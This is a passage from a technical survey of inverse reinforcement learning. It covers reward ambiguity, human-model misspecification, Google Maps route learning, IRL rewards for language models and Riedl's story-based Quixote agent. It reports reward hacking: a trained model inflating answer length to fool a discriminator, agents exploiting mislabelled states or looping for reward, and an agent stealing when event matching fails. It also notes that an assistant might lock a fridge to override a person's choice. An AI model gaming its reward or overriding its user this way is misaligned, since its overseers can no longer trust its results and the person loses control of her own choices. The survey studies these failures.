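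Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house at poker and only an unlikely hand could beat her, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. Brains have no named variables, and even in a program we would have to trust that one called "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests.

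Asking Alice what she values would be easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so using it requires an assumption about her honesty and self-knowledge. Even the order of the questions can change people's reports of their own values.

Correctly separating a person's goals from her mistakes creates a new risk. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that maximises an imperfectly rational person's true reward can gain by taking decisions away from her. For example, an assistant that was sure which meal she wanted might lock the fridge to stop her from choosing another. The paper's model has no term for the person's interest in deciding for herself.

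### How far a wrong human model misleads

In practice, designers pick one planner that seems roughly right rather than considering every conceivable one, so they need to know how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each common model tolerates, given unlimited data. They use two standards. The weaker requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

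| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

Suppose a person values options A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, but picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time because C is easier to reach. Fitting a Boltzmann model with α = 1 to these choices gives B a value of log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 relative to A, and C a value of log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The model correctly ranks A first, so an agent using it behaves well when A is available. If A runs out, the agent chooses C, the worst option, over B.

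None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result surprising because researchers often choose that number fairly arbitrarily. In the snack example, a model that assumes too much patience accounts for her impatience by assigning too low a reward to whatever comes later. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of features generally doesn't help.

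These results count any difference in the best policies as a failure, however small, but a nearly correct discount factor might still give a nearly correct policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and scale, so two rewards that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, and exact opposites are at distance 1. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the human model can still produce very large errors in the reward.

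Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more mixed conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They constructed tiny biases in behaviour that cause huge errors in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can make the reward's parameters almost arbitrarily wrong. But Hong and colleagues also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They report that experiments with simulated and human data agreed with their theory.

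An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a driver doesn't care about hills and chooses between two roads whose steepness differs by 0.01. The steeper road is on the right, and a slight habit of turning right makes her take it 51% of the time. The log odds are log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04, so a Boltzmann model gives steepness a weight of 0.04/0.01 = 4. For two roads whose steepness differs by 1, the model then predicts that she will take the steeper one 98% of the time. If the steepness of the original roads had differed by 1, the same habit would have produced a weight of only 0.04.

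The reassuring bound relies on strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit gets clearly worse as any weight moves away from its best value. With the nearly level roads, the fit hardly gets worse. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether the condition usually holds, and that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the plain distance between rewards. Rewards of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) for two options are very close by that measure but lead to opposite choices.

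A designer can act on this before collecting data by choosing situations where the options differ substantially in everything the reward might depend on. This limits the damage from small, scattered habits like the driver's, but it doesn't help with present bias, which is large and systematic.

### Building in the biases or learning them

The most direct remedy is to write the bias into the planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They modelled a demonstrator who can hold false beliefs and discount the future as the woman with the snack does. Bayesian inference then estimates the strength of the bias and the person's preferences together. In one example, a person heading for a vegetarian café comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Inference with a standard model implies that he prefers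 doughnuts, but their model can explain his choice as giving in to temptation despite preferring the café. They found that people who watched such scenes drew similar conclusions. However, the researcher must specify the form of every bias, and the method will still treat an unlisted one as a preference.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid that list in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network, whose layers imitate the steps of planning, on demonstrations from tasks with known rewards until it reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour, including their mistakes. Given a new person's policy, the program searched for the reward that would make the network behave the same way. A second version, which didn't need known rewards, started with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusted the planner and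 reward together, so its starting point served as the normative assumption.

Supervised reward inference uses known rewards more directly. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict the reward in a given state from several demonstrations, without modeling how the demonstrator plans. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the best possible estimate from the demonstrations, provided that new demonstrators make the same kinds of mistakes as those in the training data.

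On Shah and colleagues' grid-world test, a version of the method did nearly as well as possible with all six kinds of biased demonstrator, and at least matched the older method for each. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on a simulated robot arm, scoring each trained agent by how much of the distance to the goal it closed. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked anything up. The agent trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance, compared with 90% for an agent trained on the true reward, while standard imitation methods made no progress.

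The method can also learn to correct demonstrators who are consistently wrong. If the arm always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, the network learns to reverse the reflection. Training with known rewards avoids the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the learner can use them to work out how the behaviour relates to the reward. Random errors do more damage than consistent ones because they destroy information about the goal.

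This method needs many labels. In a harder test, where the arm circled a wrong position, the agent moved an object 78% of the way to its goal after 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, it moved the object only 2% of the way. If the labelled states missed regions that the agent later explored, the network sometimes predicted high rewards there, and the agent exploited them. All the demonstrators in these experiments were scripts, and the simulator supplied the true rewards. For human demonstrators, a designer can assign tasks with known goals, such as putting a block on a shelf. It is much less clear where to get known rewards for what someone wants from a career, or whether people make the same kinds of mistakes there as they do with blocks.

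### Bounding the mistakes

A designer may not know what mistakes demonstrators make but still have an idea of how much return those mistakes lose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need only an upper limit on the return each demonstrator loses by not acting optimally. They keep every reward function under which no demonstrator loses more than their limit.

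Suppose the designer knows that a snack is worth 10 and wants to find the value v of a meal, ignoring delay. One person chose the snack, and that choice was at most 5 worse than the best option, so v is at most 15. Another chose the meal, and that choice was at most 1 worse than the best option, so v is at least 9. Each new demonstrator can narrow this range but never widen it. If the limit on a person's error is too strict, the range may exclude the true value. For example, if v were 15, a limit of 0 for the first person would wrongly imply that v is at most 10.

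These limits serve as a normative assumption, because an anti-rational person would lose far more reward than a modest limit allows. But a constant reward always satisfies them, as it does Ng and Russell's inequalities, so Kim and colleagues select the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform some policy known to be worse.

One test of the method used a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal and ignored the rest. Under the learned reward, the truly best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours whatever most demonstrators do, and at every portal most of them were wrong.

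The same pattern appeared when Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned scores ranked a perfect answer above a slightly flawed one 70% of the time on average, while maximum-entropy IRL did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In both tests the researchers had set the demonstrators' limits themselves. With real people the limits may be unknown, so they suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data.

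### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some demonstrators make fewer mistakes as they gain practice. Someone new to a film service may try every genre before settling on thrillers, and a model fitted as if her whole viewing history reflected settled tastes will overrate the genres she tried and dropped. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning.

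The first assumption is only that the learner's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then discover the learner's favourite action in each state but nothing reliable about the others. Someone who watches only thrillers might like every other genre just as much or might hate them all, and watching only thrillers would be optimal either way. The observer can identify the favourite by guessing that the learner's most recent choice is the best one. Over time, an observer who acts on this guess loses hardly more than the learner does.

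The observer can learn more if the learner is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer can then infer how much she values each option from how often she chooses it. If her average error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of time, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes somewhat more than a hundred times as many observations. The observer must know how noisy her choices are, and the bound on the observer's error is weak for options she rarely tries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results but don't test them in experiments, and they acknowledge that real people don't fit the Boltzmann model.

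### Choosing a human model and noticing a wrong one

| Approach | What the designer must supply | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in biases (Evans and colleagues) | The form of each bias | Matches people's judgments in small examples | Reads unlisted biases as preferences |
| Learned planner (Shah and colleagues) | Known rewards, or a planner that starts near rationality | Small grid worlds | Not extended to larger problems |
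| Supervised reward inference (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Many tasks with known rewards and the same kinds of mistakes | Grid worlds and simulated robot arms | Unlabelled regions; new kinds of mistakes |
| Feasible reward sets (Kim and colleagues) | A limit on each demonstrator's losses, and a worse policy | A grid world and a small language model | Wrong limits |
| Learning demonstrators (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | How the person improves, and how noisy their choices are | Proofs only | Rarely tried options |

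When copying the demonstrators isn't enough, the choice of method depends mostly on what the designer can find out. If the designer can give people tasks with known goals, supervised inference has the strongest experimental results. If psychologists have already measured the relevant bias, building it into the model of the demonstrator takes much less data. Feasible reward sets suit a group of people who are each competent at different things. For people new to a task, the simplest precaution is to leave out their early attempts, or at least to fit the early and late records separately and see whether the rewards differ.

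Whichever model the designer uses, its errors should look random. Suppose the woman with the snack makes 20 choices in which the snack is immediate, and takes it 18 times. In another 20, both options are a year away, and she takes the meal 18 times. A patient Boltzmann model fitted to all 40 choices assigns the two options equal value and predicts that she will choose each half the time. This matches her overall totals exactly, since she chose each option 20 times. But when the designer splits the data by delay, the prediction is off by 40 percentage points in each half, in opposite directions. Chance alone would typically produce an error of about 11 points in each half.

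The designer can find such clusters by comparing predictions with choices separately for each condition that might affect judgment, such as delay, fatigue, time pressure or the way the options were presented. Another warning sign is a fitted noise level that changes sharply between situations, since the model may be treating a consistent mistake as randomness. A cluster shows that the model is missing something, which could be a bias in the planner or a feature in the reward. Adding a bonus for immediacy to the reward would remove the errors here just as well as adding present bias to the planner. Before choosing between them, the designer can ask the woman, when no snack is on offer, which choice she would want an assistant to help her make.

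## Demonstration-based rewards in route planning and language models

Google has used IRL to learn drivers' preferences from more than 100 million trips, and several research groups have used it to derive rewards for language models from example answers. Both tasks are far larger than the grid worlds and simulators in which researchers usually test these methods.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

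*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) treats the world's roads as an MDP with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto the next one. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. All rewards are zero or negative, so the best route is the one with the smallest total penalty.

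Learning a reward suits route planning better than copying drivers' turns, because the right turn depends on where the driver is going. In a town with 1,000 stretches of road and three possible turns at the end of each, a reward function needs 3,000 numbers, which work for every destination. A policy needs 3,000 numbers for each of the 1,000 destinations, or 3 million in total. Barnes (2023) adds in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google can calculate all the rewards in advance, store them and answer each request with a fast search for the best route.

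The main obstacle was the repeated planning in IRL's inner loop. The engineers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also merged stretches of road that offer no choice of turn and split junctions with many exits. These last two changes made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

They then made the planning itself cheaper. Maximum-entropy IRL considers every possible route to the destination, which is slow. Assuming that drivers always take the single best route is much faster, but real drivers are too inconsistent for this to work well. The engineers' method, receding horizon inverse planning, considers all the options for the next H turns and assumes the best route after that. For each recorded trip, it works like this:

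1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, to find the best route to the destination from every stretch of road under the current reward.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, apply the soft maximum from maximum-entropy IRL H times.
3. Compare the roads that the resulting model would take with the roads the driver took, and adjust the reward to make the driver's choices more likely.

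With H = 0, the model always takes the best route, and with no limit on H, the method becomes maximum-entropy IRL. Setting H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing the nearby options carefully and the rest of the trip only roughly.

The demonstrations were anonymised trips people made over two weeks while using the app's navigation. The engineers removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, and split the rest by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly. They also measured overlap, the number of stretches the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

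| Worldwide driving | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The increase from 42.8% to 49.6% is the 15.9% relative improvement that Google quotes. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the relative improvement is 24.1%. Google also calls this a global result, but the paper's two-wheeler results come from only nine metropolitan areas.

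In tests on driving in the same nine areas, most of the improvement came from the learned reward. The hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of trips. A learned reward that was a weighted sum of the features matched 45.5%, and a neural network matched 46.3%. Giving every connection in the road network its own adjustable number raised this to 49.3%, and combining those numbers with the neural network gave 50.3%. With that combined reward, maximum-entropy IRL reached 50.1%, so the new planning method mostly saved time.

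Some of the largest of these adjustable numbers correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google Maps had been sending drivers on a long detour because a gate made the direct road look private. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for it. The adjustment is useful there, but it can't be used to infer drivers' preferences on other roads. Models trained in one region also did worse in others. The held-out trips came from later or earlier dates on the same road network, so they don't test how well the reward would work on roads without recorded trips.

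### What matching drivers leaves out

A higher match rate means the system predicts drivers' routes better, but the measure counts a driver's route as correct even if the driver took a slow road out of habit. It also scores each trip separately, so it can't show what happens when the app sends thousands of people down the same road.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL and imitation learning in transport, points out that observed routes may not reveal what the population prefers, because a platform selects them. If a driver follows the app's suggestion, IRL treats that suggestion as the driver's preference. This probably favoured Google's existing system in the comparison, so it doesn't explain the improvement. But the learned reward may reflect some of the existing system's routing biases.

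Barnes reports that the learned reward also improved routes in live experiments with users, but gives no figures. Google can't release the trip data for privacy reasons, so outside researchers can't repeat the study. The 2026 review still classes the study as emerging evidence. Across transport research, the review finds little evidence on whether learned rewards predict responses to real interventions or transfer between road networks. In one study of taxis in Shanghai, a learned reward predicted routes to destinations left out of its training, but this doesn't show that it would work in another city.

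Google has since added a navigation tool to Maps that is supposed to explain the pros and cons of different routes more clearly, according to WTOP News' *Google overhauls its Maps app, adding in more AI features* (2026). This could help drivers whose preferences differ from the average user's.

### From routes to text

When text is treated as an MDP, each token is an action and a demonstration is an expert's answer to a prompt. Developers can generate as many other trajectories as they like without human help, but they lack a way to score them.

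Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't provide a reward signal, because it is behaviour cloning and only copies the expert's answers. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that this predictably affects which answers the model gives.

SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the expert's answers. Here p is the probability that the expert gives an answer, and q is the probability that the model does. The reverse KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the model's answers. Suppose an expert gives two good answers, A and B, equally often, and a bad answer, C, once in a thousand times. A model too limited to copy this exactly might have to settle for one of two approximations:

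| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | | |
| Spread-out model | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.39 | 1.65 |
| Focused model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

SFT would choose the spread-out model, because forward KL heavily penalises a model that rarely gives one of the expert's answers. But that model gives the bad answer a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the focused model, which gives less varied answers but rarely one the expert wouldn't give.

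Minimising reverse KL requires knowing how likely the expert would be to write each of the model's answers, which the demonstrations don't show directly. As in other adversarial methods, a discriminator can estimate this. If D is the probability it gives that an answer came from the expert and not the model, the reward is

r = log D − log(1 − D).

If the expert is four times as likely as the model to write an answer, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.8, and the reward is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the model is four times as likely to write it, the reward is −1.39. Unlike SFT, this method can score any answer, including ones that no expert wrote.

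### Inverse-RLignment

Adversarial methods normally update the discriminator and the model in turn, which is expensive and often unstable. Sun and van der Schaar instead train the discriminator once:

1. Collect demonstrations. They used GPT-4's answers to prompts from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, about 42,700 for the helpful task and 25,600 for the harmless one.
2. Fine-tune the initial model on these answers. This was Gemma 2B for the helpful task and the older GPT-2 for the harmless one.
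3. Generate new answers with both the initial model and the fine-tuned model.
4. Train a discriminator to tell the two sets of answers apart, with the fine-tuned model's answers as the good examples.
5. Have the fine-tuned model write many answers to each new prompt, and keep the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-N sampling.

The fourth step doesn't use the expert's answers, because training the discriminator to separate them from the initial model's answers can teach it a shortcut. Suppose GPT-4 nearly always answers with a numbered list and the initial model rarely does. The discriminator can then identify GPT-4's answers from the numbering alone, and a wrong answer in a numbered list would get a higher reward than a correct answer in a paragraph.

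| Good examples | Bad examples | What the discriminator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answers | Initial model's answers | Quality, but also the expert's wording and format |
| Expert's answers | Fine-tuned model's answers | Mostly wording and format, since the quality is now closer |
| Fine-tuned model's answers | Initial model's answers | What fine-tuning changed |

The last pair worked best in the experiments. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, so they share many features that would otherwise reveal which set an answer came from. But if fine-tuning taught the model to write numbered lists, the discriminator can still learn the shortcut of rewarding them.

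With GPT-4 as the judge, answers selected using this reward beat the fine-tuned model's answers on 93% of helpful prompts and lost on 3%. On harmless prompts, they won 68% and lost 18%. Against a reward trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, the reward from demonstrations won 42% and lost 23% on harmless prompts, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpful ones. The rest were ties.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

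Inverse-RLignment used its reward only to choose between finished answers. Later studies also trained language models on rewards from demonstrations.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025), Cheng, Ma and colleagues tried to make models better at refusing harmful requests. They took 1,000 requests from each of seven categories, such as crime and privacy, and prompted a language model to answer each request with a few brief reasoning steps followed by a refusal. They then trained a reward model for each category to score these demonstrations above the answers of the model they were teaching to refuse.

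For the reinforcement learning, the researchers modified group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. If three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation to get −1.22, 0 and 1.22. They multiplied these numbers by a weight for each prompt. The weight was higher if the model's answer was still very different from the demonstration, and it also depended on the difference between their rewards.

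StrongReject measures how well a model resists attempts to talk it into harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GRPO with an ordinary reward | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GRPO with the IRL rewards | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| IRL rewards with prompt weights | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The learned rewards helped both models by about the same amount, but most of Qwen's improvement came from the weights. The weights also improved training methods that didn't use IRL, so the results in the bottom row don't come only from learning from demonstrations. The full method didn't make the models worse at school mathematics, where Llama scored 88.1% after this training and 72.0% after SFT.

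Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, try to limit shortcuts by restricting the discriminator's inputs. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and the length. The discriminator is a simple formula of these numbers, their squares and their products, so developers can inspect what it rewards. PARED trains the model on this reward and regularly refits the discriminator to the model's latest answers.

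The demonstrations were answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the trained models' answers against the original model's. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each trained model won, excluding ties. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the alternatives, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

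| Training method | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | |
| SFT, then training on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED worked better as an addition to SFT than as a replacement for it, but with only 500, PARED alone beat SFT. Its lead over DPO is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap.

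The results also depended on the model. With Gemma 3-4B, SFT won 50.1% of prompts. SFT followed by PARED, which learns from the demonstrations how to weigh the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, won 61.8%, but SFT followed by training directly on the average of those scores won 75.9%. In another test with Qwen, on different prompts and with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED without SFT did best, winning 71.7% of prompts.

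Other researchers have applied similar ideas to reasoning. Wiliński and colleagues describe RARO, a 2025 method that doesn't need a program to check whether answers are correct because it trains a critic on pairs of expert and model answers. VARL, from 2026, uses such a program and adds a discriminator trained on demonstrations, to make the program's flaws harder for the model to exploit.

### Equal data and equal cost

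The improvements over SFT could come from the learned reward, or from extra data and computation.

| Study | Compared with SFT | Compared with rewards from human preferences | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and van der Schaar | Same demonstrations, but many answers generated for each prompt | Different data, with mixed results | GPT-4 and public reward models |
| Cheng and colleagues | Same stated training budget, but different data | Same stated training budget, but different data | Each benchmark's official metric |
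| Wiliński and colleagues | Same demonstrations, but extra training and a separate scoring model | Not tested | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

None of these studies shows that IRL beats SFT with the same data and the same amount of computation. The 2026 study comes closest to matching the data, since SFT and PARED used the same demonstrations, but only PARED had access to the scores of a much larger model, Gemma 3 27B. Cheng and colleagues trained their baselines on existing preference datasets and their reward models on the new refusals, so the refusals might account for some of the improvement. Fine-tuning a model on the same refusals would have helped separate their effect from that of the reward models.

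There is even less evidence that demonstrations can replace human comparisons. PARED's DPO baseline treated the expert's answer as better than the model's without anyone comparing the two. In Sun and van der Schaar's study, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the final answers, so any bias toward its own style would have made the method look better. In all three studies, the demonstrations came from language models rather than people.

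### Rewarding the expert's style

A discriminator learns whatever best separates the expert's answers from the model's, which may have little to do with why the expert's answers are good. Cheng and colleagues report that their reward models scored the prepared refusal above the model's own answer 91.1% of the time. But the prepared refusals all follow the same format, so a reward model could do well on this test by recognising the format.

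Wiliński and colleagues observed a shortcut of this kind during training. When they trained the discriminator once and then froze it, it gave higher rewards to longer answers. The model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, although the expert's averaged only 532. For adult users, an increase of that size multiplied the discriminator's odds that an answer was the expert's by about 11, ignoring interactions between length and other features. By the end, the discriminator scored a typical model answer above a typical expert answer about 92% of the time. Yet the trained model beat the original model on only 58.1% of prompts, compared with 79.0% after SFT alone.

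Refitting the discriminator during training kept answers to about 648 tokens and raised the win rate to 85.8%. Removing length from the features and keeping the discriminator frozen worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 83.7%. When training started from the original model without SFT, removing length worked better than keeping it and refitting. But developers can remove a shortcut only if they know about it, and a neural network that takes the whole answer as input has far more possible shortcuts than a formula with eight inputs. The judge might also be biased toward some of the same styles or lengths as the discriminator, in which case the win rate would not reveal the problem.

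Refitting works because it rewards only the remaining differences between the model's answers and the expert's. Once the model's answers are as long as the expert's, extra length no longer helps to tell them apart. The reward therefore fades as the model becomes more like the expert, and does little to improve the model beyond its demonstrations. A frozen reward can push a model past the expert, but it may make answers longer just as easily as it makes them better. Before relying on a frozen reward, developers can rewrite some of the expert's correct answers in a plain style, put some wrong answers in the expert's style, and check which get the higher reward.

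## Turning stories into a reward function

Unlike a demonstrator, a storyteller doesn't have to perform a task, only describe it. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) hypothesised that an AI system that understood stories could learn the unstated values of the culture that produced them. No programmer could list everything an agent shouldn't do. Riedl told Vice that there is also no large collection of moral and immoral behaviour to learn from, but that stories contain many examples of both.

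Almost anyone can tell a story, including people who would struggle to operate a robot. A story can also reveal what a character is thinking, as Riedl points out in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), whereas an observer has to guess a demonstrator's thoughts.

Stories are harder to turn into a reward than demonstrations are. Storytellers skip steps that seem obvious, such as walking to the bank before robbing it. They don't know the agent's environment, so they may describe actions that the agent can't take. An event in a story may also depend on something that happened long before, as when a bank teller calls the police because of an earlier threat. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

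### How Quixote works

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, describe how their system, Quixote, deals with these problems in six steps:

1. Collect stories about the same task. Crowd workers write them in simple sentences, each with one verb and no pronouns.
2. Group sentences with similar meanings into events, and discard any sentence that fits no group.
3. Learn the orders in which the events can happen, and generate the plots that those orders allow, including ones that nobody told.
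4. Match the events to the agent's actions, and drop every event that has no match.
5. Merge the remaining plots into a trajectory tree. Plots that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge, so each path from the root to a leaf is one plot.
6. Reward the agent for any action that matches a possible next event in the tree, and move its position in the tree to that event.

For the matching, Quixote turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. It adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence and in the name of each action. The similarity between an event E and an action A is then

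sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A), summed over the n sentences e in the event.

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An action matches an event if their similarity exceeds a threshold the designer chooses.

The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, which lets it find the steps that the tellers left out. Quixote treats the plots as a range of acceptable behaviour and is meant to keep the agent within it, whereas IRL searches for a reward that explains every example.

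The agent's state includes its position in the tree, which stops it from repeating a rewarded action for ever. In the bank-robbery study below, an action that advances the plot earns 2 times its similarity to the event, and every other action earns −1. Suppose that entering and leaving the bank each match an event at 0.8, earning 1.6, and that Quixote rewarded them every time. The robber could walk in and out for ever, like the boat in the lagoon. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, this would earn 1.6/(1 − 0.9) = 16, more than any finite plot with equally good matches. With the tree, entering the bank once moves the robber on to the next event, and entering it again earns −1.

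The tree also handles events that depend on the distant past, because the agent's position in it records what has already happened. But the agent has to learn what to do at every node, so training takes longer with a bigger tree.

### The bank robbery

Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote in a simulated bank with a robber called John, a teller called Sally and the police. One program controlled all the characters, choosing among 97 actions. They first tried two simple rewards without any stories. When they rewarded the program for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded it for John leaving with the money, he walked in, emptied the cash register and left without dealing with Sally.

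The researchers then used 60 crowdsourced stories of a typical bank robbery. The third step produced about 350,000 plots, most of which had the same events in slightly different orders. When the researchers matched events to actions by hand, the program acted out one of these plots. With automatic matching, the result depended on the threshold.

| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Behaviour |
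|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same as with matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Followed a plot, but with the gun in odd places |

When the threshold is high, some events match no action and can drop out of the story. At 0.8, this happened to the events that involved the police. At 0.7, Quixote found no match for Sally taking the money from the register, but the program learned to have her do it anyway.

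A low threshold produces false matches. At 0.6, John showing Sally his gun counted as several different events, including "John sees Sally", which no action in the simulation really fits. Showing the gun gave a reward of at least 1.2 each time, while an action that matched nothing gave -1.

Harrison and Riedl counted a policy as consistent if the events it completed formed one of the plots, and the policy at 0.6 passed this test. The test used the same matches as the reward, so it couldn't detect a false match. They found the problem by looking at what the characters did.

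### The trip to the pharmacy

In another paper called *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl gave the agent a more ordinary errand. It has to bring drugs home from a pharmacy, preferably strong ones, which require a prescription. It can get examined at a clinic or a doctor's office, but each examination has a 25% chance of failing. It can also steal the drugs, which takes fewer steps than buying them.

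The researchers wrote 213 stories themselves and matched the events to actions by hand. Each event gave a reward of 10 times the share of stories that contained it, and everything else gave a reward of −1. The trained agent never stole. It went to the clinic, then the bank, then the pharmacy. If the clinic didn't give it a prescription, it tried the doctor after the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

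In an online study, 83 people watched pairs of replays and chose the more humanlike agent. One replay always showed the Quixote agent. The other showed either a baseline agent, which earned a reward only for getting home with drugs, or a script based on how three people had played.

| Compared with | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | First succeeds | 23 | 2 | 7 |
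| Baseline | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human script | First succeeds | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human script | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human script | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Quixote clearly beat the baseline but lost to the human script whenever an examination failed. People kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, while the agent went to the bank between attempts because that was quicker. The ratings are fairly noisy. When the first examination succeeded, the Quixote agent and the human script did the same things, yet raters called one of them more humanlike in 12 of 33 answers. Raters also judged how human the behavior seemed, not how good it was.

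Some errors in matching events made the agent steal. Harrison and colleagues removed one event at a time from the tree, as if the matching had missed it. Most removals did no harm, but the agent stole when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs. It also stole when "buy strong drugs" matched both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to offset the extra step.

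Suppose both actions earn 10, but purchasing requires the agent to ask first, which subtracts 1. Purchasing then earns 9 and picking up earns 10, so the agent steals. If the designer weights the rewards by similarity, 0.8 for purchasing and 0.6 for picking up, purchasing earns 8 − 1 = 7 and picking up earns 6. The agent now purchases, but a small change in either similarity could reverse this. A GreaterWrong post about the 2016 paper quotes Riedl as saying that Quixote hasn't learned the lesson "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories.

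### A classifier trained on a comic strip

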